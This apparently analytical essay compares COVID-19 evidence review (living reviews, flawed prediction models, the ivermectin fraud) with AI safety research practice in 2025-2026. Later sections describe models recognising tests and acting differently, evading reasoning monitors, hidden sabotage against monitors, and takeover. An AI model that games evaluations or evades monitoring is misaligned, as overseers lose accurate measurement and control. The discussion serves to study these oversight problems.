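Doctors did not have time to read all the research on COVID-19. By the end of February 2022, scientists had published more than 314,000 articles and preprints, and about 14,500 more were appearing every month. Researchers built two kinds of system to sort them. In a living systematic review, a team collects all the evidence on a question and updates its answer as new studies appear. A rapid review service asks experts to judge individual preprints within days or weeks.

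### How COVID-NMA worked

COVID-NMA was a living review of COVID-19 treatments and vaccines, run by an international group led by Cochrane France, part of a network that reviews medical evidence. According to Oikonomidi and colleagues, two people independently searched PubMed and medRxiv for new studies every day. The team also checked trial registries every week for planned studies. For each new trial, two reviewers separately copied out the results and rated the risk of bias, meaning how likely the trial's design or conduct was to distort its result. They wrote to the investigators for missing information. The team then recalculated the combined results and posted them on a public website.

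The group eventually included 576 randomised trials of treatments and 186 of vaccines. Most were small. *Transparency and reporting characteristics of COVID-19 randomized controlled trials* examined 251 of them and found a median of 101 participants. Just over half of the 251 were preprints, so a team that waited for journals would have missed much of the evidence.

The letters NMA stand for network meta-analysis, a way to compare drugs that nobody has tested against each other. If some trials compare drug A with usual care and others compare drug B with usual care, then

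$$d_{AB} = d_A - d_B, \qquad SE_{AB} = \sqrt{SE_A^2 + SE_B^2}$$

where $d_A$ and $d_B$ are the effects of each drug against usual care, on a logarithmic scale, and $SE$ is the standard error. Suppose A cuts the risk of hospital admission by 60 percent and B cuts it by 30 percent. Patients on A then have 0.4/0.7, or 57 percent, of the risk of patients on B. If both original estimates are equally precise, this indirect one has a margin of error about 1.4 times as large.

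The calculation also assumes that the two sets of patients were similar, which was doubtful when vaccines, variants and usual care kept changing. Cochrane's *The COVID-NMA project*, a set of training slides, warned against overemphasizing the statistics when there were very few data and some papers might be retracted.

Each update to a living review tests the data again, which raises the risk of a false positive, just as repeated analyses do in a single trial. Review teams can use stricter statistical thresholds to offset this, as trial teams do.

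### From evidence to a recommendation

Doctors need treatment recommendations as well as average results from trials. In September 2020 WHO and *The BMJ* began publishing a guideline that they revised as trial results came out. By November 2023 the guideline, *A living WHO guideline on drugs for covid-19* (2020), was in its fourteenth version, written by Agarwal, Hunt and colleagues. It relied on living meta-analyses, including *Drug treatments for covid-19* (2020), for which Reed Siemieniuk and colleagues searched WHO's literature database and six Chinese ones.

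A WHO steering committee decides when there is enough new evidence to reconsider a drug. A panel of doctors, other experts and patients then rates the certainty of the evidence from very low to high and considers whether well-informed patients would want the drug. The panel can recommend the drug strongly, recommend it conditionally, advise against it, or restrict it to clinical trials.

New versions of the guideline usually followed new trial results. The fifth version, summarised by Rochweg (2021), responded to the tocilizumab findings from RECOVERY and REMAP-CAP, and strongly recommended tocilizumab and a closely related drug for severely ill patients. It came out on 6 July 2021, almost five months after RECOVERY announced its result. The first version, which recommended steroids, came out 80 days after the dexamethasone announcement, and British hospitals had been using dexamethasone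 since the day of that announcement. The guideline was therefore too slow to be the first source of advice, though it was probably more useful in countries without a strong guideline body of their own.

A recommendation could also change even though the trial results behind it were still correct. Sotrovimab, an antibody treatment, had worked in trials against earlier variants of the virus. By January 2023 laboratory tests showed that it barely neutralised the variants then circulating, so the panel recommended against it. The panel accepted laboratory tests as enough to rule out a treatment, but said it would still require clinical trials before recommending a new antibody.

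In 2023 the panel also lowered its threshold for a worthwhile benefit. It had originally assumed that patients with mild illness would want a drug only if it cut their risk of going to hospital by at least 6 percentage points, but it reduced this to 1.5 points, partly because the drugs were by then better understood. A drug that halves the risk lowers it by 3 points for a patient who starts at 6 percent, 1.5 points for one at 3 percent, and 0.25 points for one at 0.5 percent. The panel therefore recommended the antiviral nirmatrelvir-ritonavir for patients at the two higher levels of risk and advised against it for those at the lowest.

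Britain's guideline body, NICE, revised its advice faster. Its staff searched for new evidence every week and checked on unfinished trials every month. *Lifespan of COVID‐19 living guideline recommendations* (McFarlane, Mercer and colleagues, 2024) found that NICE published updates an average of 29 days after deciding they were needed. Half of its recommendations on drugs lasted less than 335 days, whereas an ordinary NICE guideline lasts about five years. But 1,074 of the 1,182 recommendations in the study rested on the committee's consensus and cited no studies, so weekly searches could have done little to improve most of them.

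### Hundreds of prediction models

Doctors also wanted to know which patients were likely to become dangerously ill. Many research teams built models to predict this, from simple scores to machine learning systems that read lung scans. Wynants, Van Calster and colleagues (2020) set out to review them all in *Prediction models for diagnosis and prognosis of covid-19*. They found 31 models in searches up to 24 March 2020 and 66 by 7 April. By February 2021 the total was 731, including tests of existing models on new patients.

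In the April 2020 update, Wynants and colleagues rated all 66 models at high or unclear risk of bias and recommended none of them. Some of the models had perfect or near-perfect scores that came from weak tests. One team predicted severe illness in children from two blood measurements and got a perfect score, but only 8 of its 105 patients were severely ill, and it tested the model on the same children it had used to build it. Another team's model was almost perfect at telling scans of patients with COVID-19 from scans of patients without it. The team had tested it on infected patients from China and uninfected patients from the United States, so the model could have scored well by detecting differences between the two countries' scanners.

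The final version, published in 2022, focused on the 606 models and tests that predicted future illness. Many had several faults, and Wynants and colleagues rated 545 of them (90 percent) at high risk of bias, 32 at unclear risk and 29 at low risk.

| Fault | Share of the 606 | Why it matters |
|---|---|---|
| Too few patients | 67% | The model learns accidents of the sample |
| Incomplete or unsuitable measures of performance | 56% | Readers cannot tell whether the predicted risks are right |
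| Poor handling of missing data | 48% | Patients with complete records may differ from the rest |
| No proper allowance for overfitting | 41% | The reported accuracy is too high |

Overfitting means fitting a model to chance patterns in the data. Suppose a team checks 40 blood measurements that have nothing to do with a patient's survival. On average, two will seem to predict death at the usual 5% significance threshold. A model based on those two will look useful in the team's own patients but be worthless in anyone else. The typical new model used data from 414 patients, of whom 74 had the outcome it was meant to predict.

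The most common measure of performance was the C index, the chance that a model gives a higher risk to a patient who goes on to have the outcome than to one who does not. Random guessing scores 0.5. The median score among models for patients with COVID-19 was 0.81. In the only study with a low risk of bias that tested existing models, scores ranged from 0.56 to 0.78. That study had 411 patients from one British centre, so it is weak evidence about any particular model.

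A model with a good C index can still be seriously wrong about the size of a risk. If it predicts a 20 percent risk for patients whose actual risk is 10 percent, and a 40 percent risk for those whose actual risk is 20 percent, it still ranks them perfectly. A hospital that admits everyone above 15 percent would then admit both groups when it meant to admit only the second. Researchers plotted predicted risks against actual ones for only about a quarter of the models.

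One serious fault was enough to fail a model, so some of the models that failed may have worked reasonably well, and the 90 percent figure sounds somewhat worse than it is. Other researchers used the review to choose models to test in *Clinical prediction models for mortality in patients with covid-19*. Every candidate in the July 2020 update had a high risk of bias somewhere, so they had to accept some faults. But Wynants and colleagues found that a quarter of the 606 had problems only in the analysis. Those teams had collected suitable data and then wasted it, which a statistician could have prevented without delaying the work much.

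Only seven of the 381 new models had a low risk of bias. Wynants and colleagues considered eight models promising, including one that had done well in the British test, but said that even these needed more checking. Four of the eight were versions of QCovid, which predicts the risk of hospital admission or death across the British population. Most of the other four were for patients already in hospital or an emergency department. In November 2023 the WHO panel still had no credible tool for judging which patients with mild illness were likely to need hospital care, so it had to define its three risk groups from observational data.

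Much of this effort would have been better spent on testing a few models in many hospitals. The living review could show that researchers were producing hundreds of similar models, but it could not make them stop. It was also slow by the end. The final version, for which more than 40 people extracted data, appeared about 17 months after the last search.

### The ivermectin trials

A careful reader could find the prediction models' faults in the papers, but research on ivermectin, a cheap drug for parasitic worms, exposed a weakness in reviews themselves. In November 2020, Ahmed Elgazzar of Benha University in Egypt and his colleagues posted a preprint reporting that ivermectin cut deaths by about 90 percent in a trial with several hundred participants.

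Two well-known meta-analyses included the trial. Andrew Bryant of Newcastle University and his colleagues concluded that ivermectin reduced deaths by 62 percent, and a team led by Andrew Hill of the University of Liverpool put the figure at 56 percent. Campaigners for the drug cited both as proof that it worked.

A single false trial can have this much influence because deaths are rare in most small trials. Suppose a useless drug has five honest trials, each with 100 treated and 100 untreated patients and 5 deaths in each group. A sixth, fabricated trial reports 2 deaths among 200 treated patients and 24 among 200 untreated ones. The six trials together have 27 deaths among 700 treated patients and 49 among 700 untreated ones. The drug now seems to cut deaths by 45 percent, and chance alone would produce a difference that large only about 1 percent of the time.

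Jack Lawrence, a master's student in London, was studying the Egyptian preprint for a course when he found that parts of the text were plagiarised, so he looked at the trial's data file. Some patients had died before the trial began, and blocks of records appeared to be copies of one another. The preprint server, Research Square, withdrew the paper in July 2021. Lawrence and four other researchers investigated ivermectin trials and found serious problems in several more.

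Bryant's team removed only the Egyptian trial and still found a benefit. Hill's team left out every trial with signs of possible fraud or a high risk of bias, and its estimated reduction in deaths fell to 10 percent. The interval around that estimate ran from a 43 percent reduction to a 42 percent increase, so the remaining trials gave no good evidence that the drug saved lives.

Reviewers had missed the fraud because they normally work from published summaries. Bias ratings depend on what a paper reports about its methods, and someone who invents patients can also invent a good method of randomisation. Lawrence and his colleagues proposed that meta-analysts should ask for each patient's anonymised records and leave out trials whose investigators refuse. This check would have caught the copied records, and the Surgisphere papers needed it too. It would also exclude some honest trials whose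 investigators could not get permission to share records, but that loss is probably acceptable in an emergency, when the result affects millions of people.

WHO's panel had avoided the mistake without detecting any fraud. On 31 March 2021, more than three months before the preprint was withdrawn, it recommended using ivermectin only in clinical trials because the evidence was too uncertain. It was still cautious in 2023. The combined trials still seemed to show fewer deaths among severely ill patients who took the drug, but Agarwal and colleagues rated this evidence as very low certainty because of the risk of bias and the small numbers.

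The panel was slow, however, to reach a firm answer on ivermectin. TOGETHER, a large trial in Brazil, reported in March 2022 that the drug did not keep patients out of hospital. WHO did not advise against it outright for mild illness until November 2023.

### Reviewing preprints in days

A living review can take weeks to assess a new paper, but journalists may report on the paper the day it appears. Several groups therefore tried to review preprints as they came out. In January 2020, PREreview, which had encouraged scientists to review preprints since 2017, opened a site for outbreak research with Outbreak Science. Any researcher could fill in a short questionnaire there about a preprint's methods and conclusions.

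Johns Hopkins University had its staff and students choose and summarise important papers. Each summary opened with a short verdict headed "Our take", then listed the study's design, findings, strengths and limitations. In their summary of the Santa Clara survey by Bendavid and colleagues, the reviewers pointed out that similar antibody tests had specificities from 93 to 100 percent, and that the survey team had not adjusted for age. A reporter could have learned in a minute that the data did not support the headline claim.

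MIT Press and the University of California, Berkeley, launched *Rapid Reviews: COVID-19* in the summer of 2020. Its staff used software to help sort new preprints, and its editors invited experts to review the ones that seemed most important or most likely to mislead. The journal aimed to publish reviews within about two weeks, usually with the reviewers' names. Reviewers also rated how well the evidence supported the claims, on a scale from "strong" to "misleading".

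The journal's best-known test was a paper posted that September by Li-Meng Yan, a virologist who had left Hong Kong for the United States, and three colleagues. They posted it on Zenodo, an open repository that does not screen papers as medRxiv does. They argued that a Chinese laboratory had built the coronavirus from one of two known bat viruses. Both of those viruses differ from the coronavirus at more than 3,000 positions in the genome. RaTG13 differs at well under half as many, and even it was far too different to be the direct parent.

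A separate group at Johns Hopkins published a detailed rebuttal a week later. *Rapid Reviews* published its reviews within three weeks of the original posting. Its reviewers, who included Robert Gallo, one of the scientists who identified HIV, found the paper's claims misleading and unsupported by its data. Both responses were much faster than a journal's usual process, but Yan had been on national television the day after posting the paper. The reviews gave journalists named experts to quote but did little for people who had already heard the claim.

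None of these services could review more than a small fraction of the preprints. bioRxiv and medRxiv alone posted about 1,000 on COVID-19 in an average month of 2020. Having two reviewers spend four hours each on every preprint would have taken 8,000 hours a month, the equivalent of about 50 people working full time, and most suitable experts were already busy with the pandemic. It made more sense for the services to concentrate on preprints that were attracting public attention, because a bad preprint does little harm if nobody reads it.

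Peer reviews of preprints would also have been more useful if the teams running living reviews had received them automatically. Davidson (2024), in a thesis based on COVID-NMA's trials, proposed making them a formal part of the living review process. Davidson's preliminary comparison of trial registries with published reports found that most of the outcome data did not match, so reviewers need to check both.

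### Duplicated and abandoned reviews

The teams writing living reviews repeated some of the waste they were trying to reduce. By November 2022 there were 97 living reviews on COVID-19, including four on the accuracy of rapid antigen tests and three on long-term symptoms. The teams had updated only 34 of the 97. They had updated seven of the nine reviews from the first half of 2020, compared with seven of the 22 from the first half of 2021.

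Living reviews were hard to sustain. One team reviewing COVID-19 infections without symptoms had to deal with 100 to 200 new records every week. Its seven core members were overwhelmed and recruited 20 volunteers, who each promised at least three hours a month but needed training first. The team later narrowed its question and excluded the smallest studies. The shared database of COVID-19 papers it had relied on closed in March 2022.

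Living reviews could also suddenly lose access to their sources. Maguire and colleagues were tracking trial registrations every week when, on 24 March 2020, heavy traffic made WHO's central registry unusable for anyone outside WHO. They had to wait until 1 April to download the COVID-19 records.

None of the 97 teams had clearly announced that its review was over. Without such an announcement, readers of anything they expect to be current, including regularly updated reports on AI safety, cannot tell whether an old conclusion has survived recent checks or nobody has checked it. *The BMJ* handled this better by limiting living reviews to two years unless the editors and authors agreed to continue. The journal's final version of *A living WHO guideline on drugs for covid-19* (2020) told readers that it was the last and directed them to WHO's website for later updates. Wynants and colleagues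 reasonably dropped models for diagnosing COVID-19 from their last update because hospitals by then had enough tests and no longer needed to guess who was infected.

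## AI safety research under time pressure in 2025 and 2026

AI safety researchers publish much as COVID-19 researchers did in 2020, quickly and mostly without waiting for journals. They also have early versions of some of the institutions that helped in the pandemic, though several are short pilots and others are only proposals.

### How results appear and who checks them

Arb Research reviews technical AI safety every year. For 2025, it searched mainly alignment preprints, a website called the Alignment Forum, and Twitter. Its review has about 800 links. The reviewers spent about two hours on each entry and admitted that they were not specialists in most of the subjects. They used only public information, so they missed work that circulates in private documents. AI companies also publish safety results in their own reports, often when they release a model.

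People act on these results quickly, perhaps before a journal would have found reviewers. METR published its assessment of Anthropic on 5 November 2026. Forecasters changed their timelines that month, and by 27 November the chair of a House of Commons committee had written to Anthropic about the assessment.

Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, tried to measure how often outsiders check alignment research. Navaie read ten papers, looking for any mention of an independent replication, an outside audit or an external attempt to break the central claim. None of the ten cited one. For zero cases in $n$ papers, the upper end of the 95 percent interval that Navaie used is

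$$\frac{1.96^2}{n+1.96^2}=\frac{3.84}{13.84}\approx 27.8\%$$

If a quarter of alignment papers cited such a check, a random sample of ten would still have about a 6 percent chance of containing none. Navaie plans a full study of at least 30 papers with two coders. If it also found none, the upper limit on the share of papers citing one would fall to about 11 percent.

The interval accounts only for chance. Navaie coded all ten papers alone, so nobody knows whether a second reader would have agreed. The measure also counts only checks that a paper cites, and most papers come out before anyone else has had time to test their results. In 2025, for example, researchers found that training a model on one narrow kind of bad behaviour could make it misbehave much more generally. Arb Research describes a quick series of follow-up work and lists an OpenAI researcher among those involved. The first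 paper came out too early to cite any of this work. Navaie's count of zero is therefore better evidence of what checks readers have on the day of publication than of how many results are eventually checked.

Navaie also scored eight influential papers from 2017 to 2023 and wrote that independent verification was near zero in every group. But in the published scores, only one of the four groups, the papers on safety testing, scored zero. The other three averaged 0.75 or 1 on a scale from 0 to 2, meaning they had some outside checking but not enough to meet Navaie's standard.

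Navaie proposes a code of eight principles whose demands increase with the stakes. Researchers sharing early ideas would mainly have to label their guesses as guesses, while a claim used to justify releasing a model would need independent verification. Researchers with confidential material could show it to vetted outsiders or publish it later. A lottery would select some important claims for outside testing, and funders would set aside 5 to 10 percent of safety research budgets for attempts to refute prominent results. Navaie acknowledges that nobody has yet shown that the code improves research.

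Mason-Williams and Mason-Williams (2025) argue in *Reproducibility*, a machine learning workshop paper, that AI researchers publish so fast and check so little that policymakers can't tell sound findings from noise. Publications in information and computer science grew by 72 percent between 2019 and 2024, compared with 26 percent in biomedical and clinical research. But the first figure covers all of computing, and a rising number of papers does not show that a larger share of them are wrong.

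Mason-Williams and Mason-Williams take their best evidence of unreliable results from other fields. In psychology, researchers repeated 100 studies and got a statistically significant result in the same direction for only 36 percent. That project took three years, and a similar one in cancer biology took eight, which is too slow for anyone who expects superintelligence by 2028. They also point out that AI researchers have an advantage, because most of their experiments need computers instead of volunteers and can often use much larger samples.

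### Anthropic's estimate and METR's check

METR's assessment of Anthropic checked a report the company had recently published. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic said publicly in August 2026 that AI had sped up its research considerably, though "not yet by a factor of 2". Anthropic was less certain in a private version of the report. Its central estimate there was just below two, which it thought was more likely too high than too low, but it said the true figure could plausibly exceed two.

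Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes how METR made this estimate. Staff equivalent to about two and a half full-time people worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. They held about 15 interviews and examined internal data on benchmark scores, computing power, staff numbers and the use of AI. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free access to its models. For its main measurement, METR took a single score that combines many benchmarks and compared how fast it had risen since October 2025 with how fast it rose before.

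| Estimate | Speed relative to the earlier rate |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's public report | Below 2 |
| Anthropic's private report | Just below 2, possibly above |
| METR's calculation from one indicator in the private report | 1.97 |
| METR's main benchmark estimate | 1.9 (95% interval 1.5–2.8) |
| The same, with other reasonable choices of analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| The same, with other developers' models included | 1.4 |

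METR suggested two explanations for the low figure in the last row. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate its later progress, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors'.

The check did not overturn Anthropic's estimate, because an interval from 1.5 to 2.8 is too wide to distinguish "just below two" from "two". Anthropic's public sentence may even be literally true. If total progress doubled and AI caused 80 percent of the acceleration, as METR guessed, AI alone would have multiplied progress by about 1.8. METR helped readers more by reporting that Anthropic had been less sure in private than in public. The proximal origin paper had likewise expressed more certainty in 2020 than its virologists felt in private. METR thought "roughly two" would have informed people better than "less than two".

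The check came out two to three months after the original. That is fast by journal standards, but if time horizons double every 3.6 months, they would have grown by a factor of 1.5 to 1.8 in that time.

Outsiders cannot repeat most of METR's analysis because Anthropic redacted so much of the evidence. METR had the right to disclose the redactions and whether its findings depended on them, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. It also wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, which makes a second opinion more valuable. On 4 December, White (2026), Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, told the Commons committee that the company could not provide the unredacted report. White accepted that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work" and called it a trade-off that the company was still assessing.

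This is much better than the Surgisphere affair, where the company refused to show its data even to the auditors. But it is worse than the case of METR's own time horizons, which a pseudonymous analyst could reanalyze because METR had published the data.

### Evaluators inside the companies

Until recently, outside evaluators often saw a model only shortly before its release. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, argues in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that this is too late. A company may use a model internally for months before releasing it, and a misaligned model could do serious damage in that time. The danger also depends on how well the company monitors its models, which outsiders can't learn by testing the model alone.

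Companies had already allowed a few short visits. In March 2026 a METR employee spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's internal monitoring, and in October METR reported a similar three-week exercise at OpenAI with an employee of Redwood Research, another safety group. Both exercises found new vulnerabilities. Several companies also gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including their raw reasoning, for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. The companies then approved what non-public information METR could include.

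In October, Anthropic announced a longer arrangement in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), in which a METR team gets access similar to an employee's. Six METR staff have company equipment and desks, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) explains that Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can require them to redact certain sensitive findings.

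OpenAI followed on 16 November. Its *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as the assessors. They publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication. Six people from Apollo Research will spend four months studying whether models try to undermine the systems that control them. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) treats one term of the agreement as essential, the right to explain publicly what limits the team worked under. In *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, Transluce says its staff will spend six weeks on site reviewing how well OpenAI's own tests detect deception and similar behaviour.

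OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised "employee level" access in September, but NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) found the pilot much more restrictive. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, agreed that the pilot fell short of the promise but welcomed it because the assessors were credible and nobody had forced OpenAI to give them access.

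These agreements resemble the dormant British trials in one useful way, because people who already know the company's systems may be present if something goes wrong. But the Apollo and Transluce pilots end after months or weeks and depend on the company's consent. The researchers' right to describe what they could not see is valuable because it lets readers judge how far to rely on a reassuring report.

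### Plans for an AI emergency

Governments have some general emergency plans, but far fewer specific to AI. Mengesha, Collins and colleagues (2026) argue in *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness*, published in August, that officials should ask which government capabilities would help in many different crises, rather than prepare mainly for the disaster that looks most likely. Influenza topped Britain's list of risks for more than a decade, but a different virus caused the COVID-19 pandemic.

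Their method starts with four kinds of crisis: loss of control over AI, concentration of power, biological threats and cyberattacks. For each, they choose scenarios to cover all eight combinations of three yes-or-no features, such as whether anyone intended the harm. They then list 65 capabilities, each pairing an action with a target, such as containing a model already in use. For every scenario, a rater decides whether each capability applies, whether the government could use it in time, and whether anything else could replace it. The rater also scores the capability's effectiveness and side effects.

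Mengesha and colleagues had time to rate only 13 of the 65 capabilities, at most twice each, and they describe the results as illustrative. Coordination between institutions ranked near the top under almost every method of setting priorities. But when they counted only actions that would stop a crisis outright, coordination helped in 4 percent of scenarios, while containing deployed models helped in 32 percent. Some loss-of-control scenarios required 12 of the 13 capabilities, so one gap could make the whole response fail. Existing institutions looked better able to handle biological and cyber crises.

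The exercise estimates what governments would need, but not what they have. Mengesha and colleagues leave that audit to future work.

Mengesha (2026) points out in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* that AI companies' safety policies also focus on preventing disasters. Mengesha proposes a public registry where AI companies, cloud providers and government agencies would say in advance what they would do in a given crisis. They could then find conflicts between their plans before they have to use them.

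None of this is a plan for research during a crisis. The closest counterpart to the pandemic protocols is METR's July 2026 outline of how independent researchers could investigate a model after it misbehaves. It covers the questions to answer, the access investigators might need and how they should share their findings. The ISARIC protocol addressed similar questions for a new disease, but it also had ethics approval, and hospitals had agreed to use it.

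### Reviews of the evidence

The International AI Safety Report, chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, is the field's most prominent review of the evidence. It first came out in January 2025, followed by two shorter updates that autumn and a second edition in February 2026.

Its companion, the Singapore Consensus (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026), sets priorities for research. More than 100 people from 13 countries contributed. The second edition, in July 2026, added a section on helping society withstand failures, because a growing number of incidents had shown that prevention was not enough. It also gave more weight to models that can detect when they are being tested, and to checking AI systems that companies use to supervise other AI systems. Bengio and colleagues wrote that existing methods could have prevented many recent incidents, so part of the problem is that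 companies do not use existing research.

Arb Research's annual review covers more individual projects and lists criticisms of them and failed ideas. A newcomer could use it to learn what people have tried. But two hours per entry is not enough to catch a fault like the copied records in the ivermectin trial, and the reviewers do not claim otherwise.

Unlike COVID-NMA, none of these publications updates a combined result as each new study appears. They also come out too rarely to keep up with models whose time horizons grow about tenfold in a year.

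### Many research bets at once

Researchers from the UK AI Security Institute and the research group Timaeus founded the nonprofit Resolution in 2026 to pursue many approaches to alignment in parallel. The founders know of no single approach that is very likely to succeed, and they plan to support several, including mathematical theories of how models learn and methods for supervising AI systems more capable than their supervisors. They want 40 to 80 full-time staff within two years.

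As with vaccines, the benefit depends on whether the approaches fail independently. If five independent approaches each have a 10 percent chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is 41 percent. But Resolution expects to rely heavily on AI to do the research. Suppose there is a 50 percent chance that this automation comes too late and every approach fails as a result. For each approach to keep its overall 10 percent chance, it would need a 20 percent chance when the automation comes soon enough. The chance of at least one success would then fall to 34 percent.

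Resolution's founders argue that one large organisation will help researchers combine ideas. Its chief scientist, Geoffrey Irving, told Reed on the *80,000 Hours Podcast* that superintelligence could arrive within two to three years. Separate groups that compared notes every six months would do so only four to six times before then. To keep the approaches from becoming too similar, Resolution plans to give its research directors a lot of freedom. It is also staying outside the AI companies, partly because its founders think safety research there has narrowed to too few ideas, and partly so that it can speak up if alignment proves too hard.

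Experienced researchers are scarce, and the founders admit that they may hire people whom other groups need. To the extent that they do, their work would replace existing projects instead of adding to them, much as overlapping COVID-19 trials competed for the same patients.

Resolution hopes to raise $100 million to $150 million at first, and at least ten times more if its early work goes well. Operation Warp Speed had at least $20 billion. A government programme on Warp Speed's scale could fund research on many alignment methods before anyone knew which would work, and some people who call for a Warp Speed for AI safety have something like this in mind.

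Others use the same comparison to argue for building powerful AI sooner. In the Washington Examiner's *We need an Operation Warp Speed for AI* (2025), the economist and AI entrepreneur Sebastien Laye wanted the US government to set targets, fund ambitious projects and coordinate computing power. Laye was certain that within a year this could produce an AI researcher able to make ten years of progress in one. The plan included protection against foreign spies but no alignment research. It might produce the automated researchers that Resolution needs, but AI companies could use them to build more capable models, leaving less time for alignment research.

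## Where the comparison with pandemics and wars fails

In a 2020 post, written in the first months of the pandemic, the AI safety researcher Victoria Krakovna asked what COVID-19 suggested about a future in which AI improves gradually, over years. People could then learn from weaker systems, act on warning signs and agree in time that there was a problem. Governments had the same opportunities with COVID-19 and wasted most of them. Western countries had at least a month's warning while the virus spread in China, but most did not use it to stock up on protective equipment or prepare enough tests. Krakovna concluded that gradual progress in AI might not be much safer than a sudden leap unless institutions improved.

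AI now improves a great deal in two months. This weakens the earlier objection that taking about two months to act, as governments did with COVID-19, was too slow for a virus but would be fast enough for AI, where governments would have years.

Jan Kulveit left alignment work at Oxford for a year to work on COVID-19, and later described when lessons from the pandemic should transfer to AI. The crisis must last for weeks or years, governments must have some role, the danger must be at least partly visible, and the public must be involved. AI in late 2026 meets these conditions fairly well. It meets the visibility condition least well, because companies use their strongest models internally before outsiders know much about them. If an AI system could take over within hours of a breakthrough, the pandemic would be almost useless as a guide.

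Kulveit's account of that year, *What we tried*, describes a group called EpidemicForecasting, which published forecasts for most countries under different policies, advised state governments in Pakistan, and joined a vaccine manufacturer's modelling work on where to hold trials. About six months after the work began, *Science* accepted the group's study of which restrictions reduced transmission. Kulveit also advised the Czech government.

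The group's failures are more instructive. Kulveit and Leech (2022) explain in *How we failed* that governments needed to know how much each restriction burdened people as well as how much it slowed the virus. The group had estimated this burden with a survey, but removed the analysis to get the paper published after reviewers objected to the method. In June 2020 the group thought it could forecast second waves about three months ahead, and it found a funder. But Oxford could not accept the money in a way that let the group hire forecasters in time, and the funder could not give $100,000 to a charity it had not vetted.

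This is the group's own assessment, and nobody knows whether the forecasts would have been any good. But the obstacles were administrative, and an alignment team that needs money or staff within weeks could easily face the same ones. The scientific methods in the nine cases are harder to transfer to alignment research.

### No deaths to count

RECOVERY's investigators could skip collecting most of the usual data because they were counting deaths, and everyone agreed on what a death was and that fewer were better. Alignment researchers have no outcome like this to measure. They can count how often a model lies in a test or tries to switch off its monitoring, but they disagree about how well these counts predict what a much more capable model would do with real power. Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, quotes a Google DeepMind researcher who thinks we can test whether an AI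 behaves well, but not yet "whether it will keep behaving well when it matters". A convenient substitute for the real outcome can mislead researchers, as negative swabs did in Marseille.

Alignment researchers also have to show that something will not happen. If testers run a model a million times without a serious incident, the true rate could still be as high as 3 in a million, at the usual 95 percent confidence level. At that rate, a model used a billion times a day would produce 3,000 incidents a day. A developer might accept 3,000 rude answers a day, but not an action that only has to succeed once to cause serious harm.

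Some useful safety research does have a countable outcome. A researcher can hide sabotage in 1,000 computer programs and count how many a monitor catches, which measures the monitor's sensitivity in the same way as an antibody test's. The research methods used in the pandemic work well for questions like this. But the result applies only to the kinds of sabotage the researcher thought of, and a capable model might try something else.

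### Subjects that recognise the test

AI models may behave differently when they are being tested, whereas a virus does not change its behavior because its host has joined a trial. OpenAI's system card for GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November 2026, reports that the model showed more signs of detecting when it was being tested. In some tests, it was also better at evading monitors that read its reasoning.

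Suppose a model does something harmful in 1 percent of real tasks, but never when it recognises a test. If it recognises half of all tests, the testers will measure a rate of 0.5 percent. The developer then changes the training, and the new version recognises 95 percent of tests but is otherwise the same. The measured rate falls to 0.05 percent, so the change seems to have removed 90 percent of the problem, although the model still does the harmful thing in 1 percent of real tasks.

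Neither a larger sample nor random assignment of tests to the two versions would reveal this. Both address errors within a trial, but this one comes from a difference between the trial and the world outside it. Patients in RECOVERY knew which treatment they were getting, and some may have behaved differently as a result, but they could not make themselves survive until the trial ended.

The war is a better comparison here than the pandemic, because U-boat commanders also watched their opponents and adapted, as they did in the Bay of Biscay. Coastal Command's scientists could follow these changes because they studied real encounters instead of exercises. AI companies can likewise examine a random sample of what their models do in real use, or build tests from records of real tasks so that they are harder for models to recognise as tests. Sampling real use is a good way to find small, common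 failures, but a poor defence against a rare and disastrous one, because the failure would do its harm before anyone discovered it.

### Many approaches and no deciding trial

Operation Warp Speed paid for six vaccines, and large trials then showed which ones worked. People who want a similar programme for alignment usually stress funding several approaches. Testing them matters at least as much, because a developer gains little from having several approaches if it cannot tell which are good.

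Suppose each approach has an independent 10 percent chance of working, and a developer has to choose one to rely on. The table compares three situations: no test at all, a test that passes 90 percent of the approaches that work and 30 percent of those that don't, and a perfect test. If several approaches pass, the developer picks one at random.

| Approaches funded | Chance of choosing one that works, with no test | With the imperfect test | With a perfect test |
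|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 9% | 10% |
| 5 | 10% | 22% | 41% |
| 22 | 10% | 25% | 90% |

With the imperfect test, only a quarter of the approaches that pass work, so the chance of success cannot exceed 25 percent however many approaches the developer funds. Increasing the number of approaches from five to 22 raises that chance by about 3 percentage points, while perfecting the test and still funding only five raises it by 19. A large alignment programme should therefore spend part of its money on better tests, even if that means funding fewer approaches.

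Developers may not have to choose a single method, since they can apply several to the same model, much as wartime engineers combined their methods of separating uranium. This helps as long as the methods do not interfere with one another and do not all fail for the same reason.

Warp Speed's planners also had a much better idea of their chances. Ahuja and colleagues estimated a 90 percent chance that a COVID-19 vaccine was possible, and other economists might have said 80 or 95. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, in comments Mowshowitz reprints, describes experts as divided between those who see a 2 to 20 percent chance that AI destroys civilisation and those who put it above 90 percent.

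### Failures that nobody can repeat

Williams could work out the right depth for the charges because aircraft had already made many unsuccessful attacks, and crews could try again with a new setting. A takeover of the kind Christiano describes would leave nobody able to try again.

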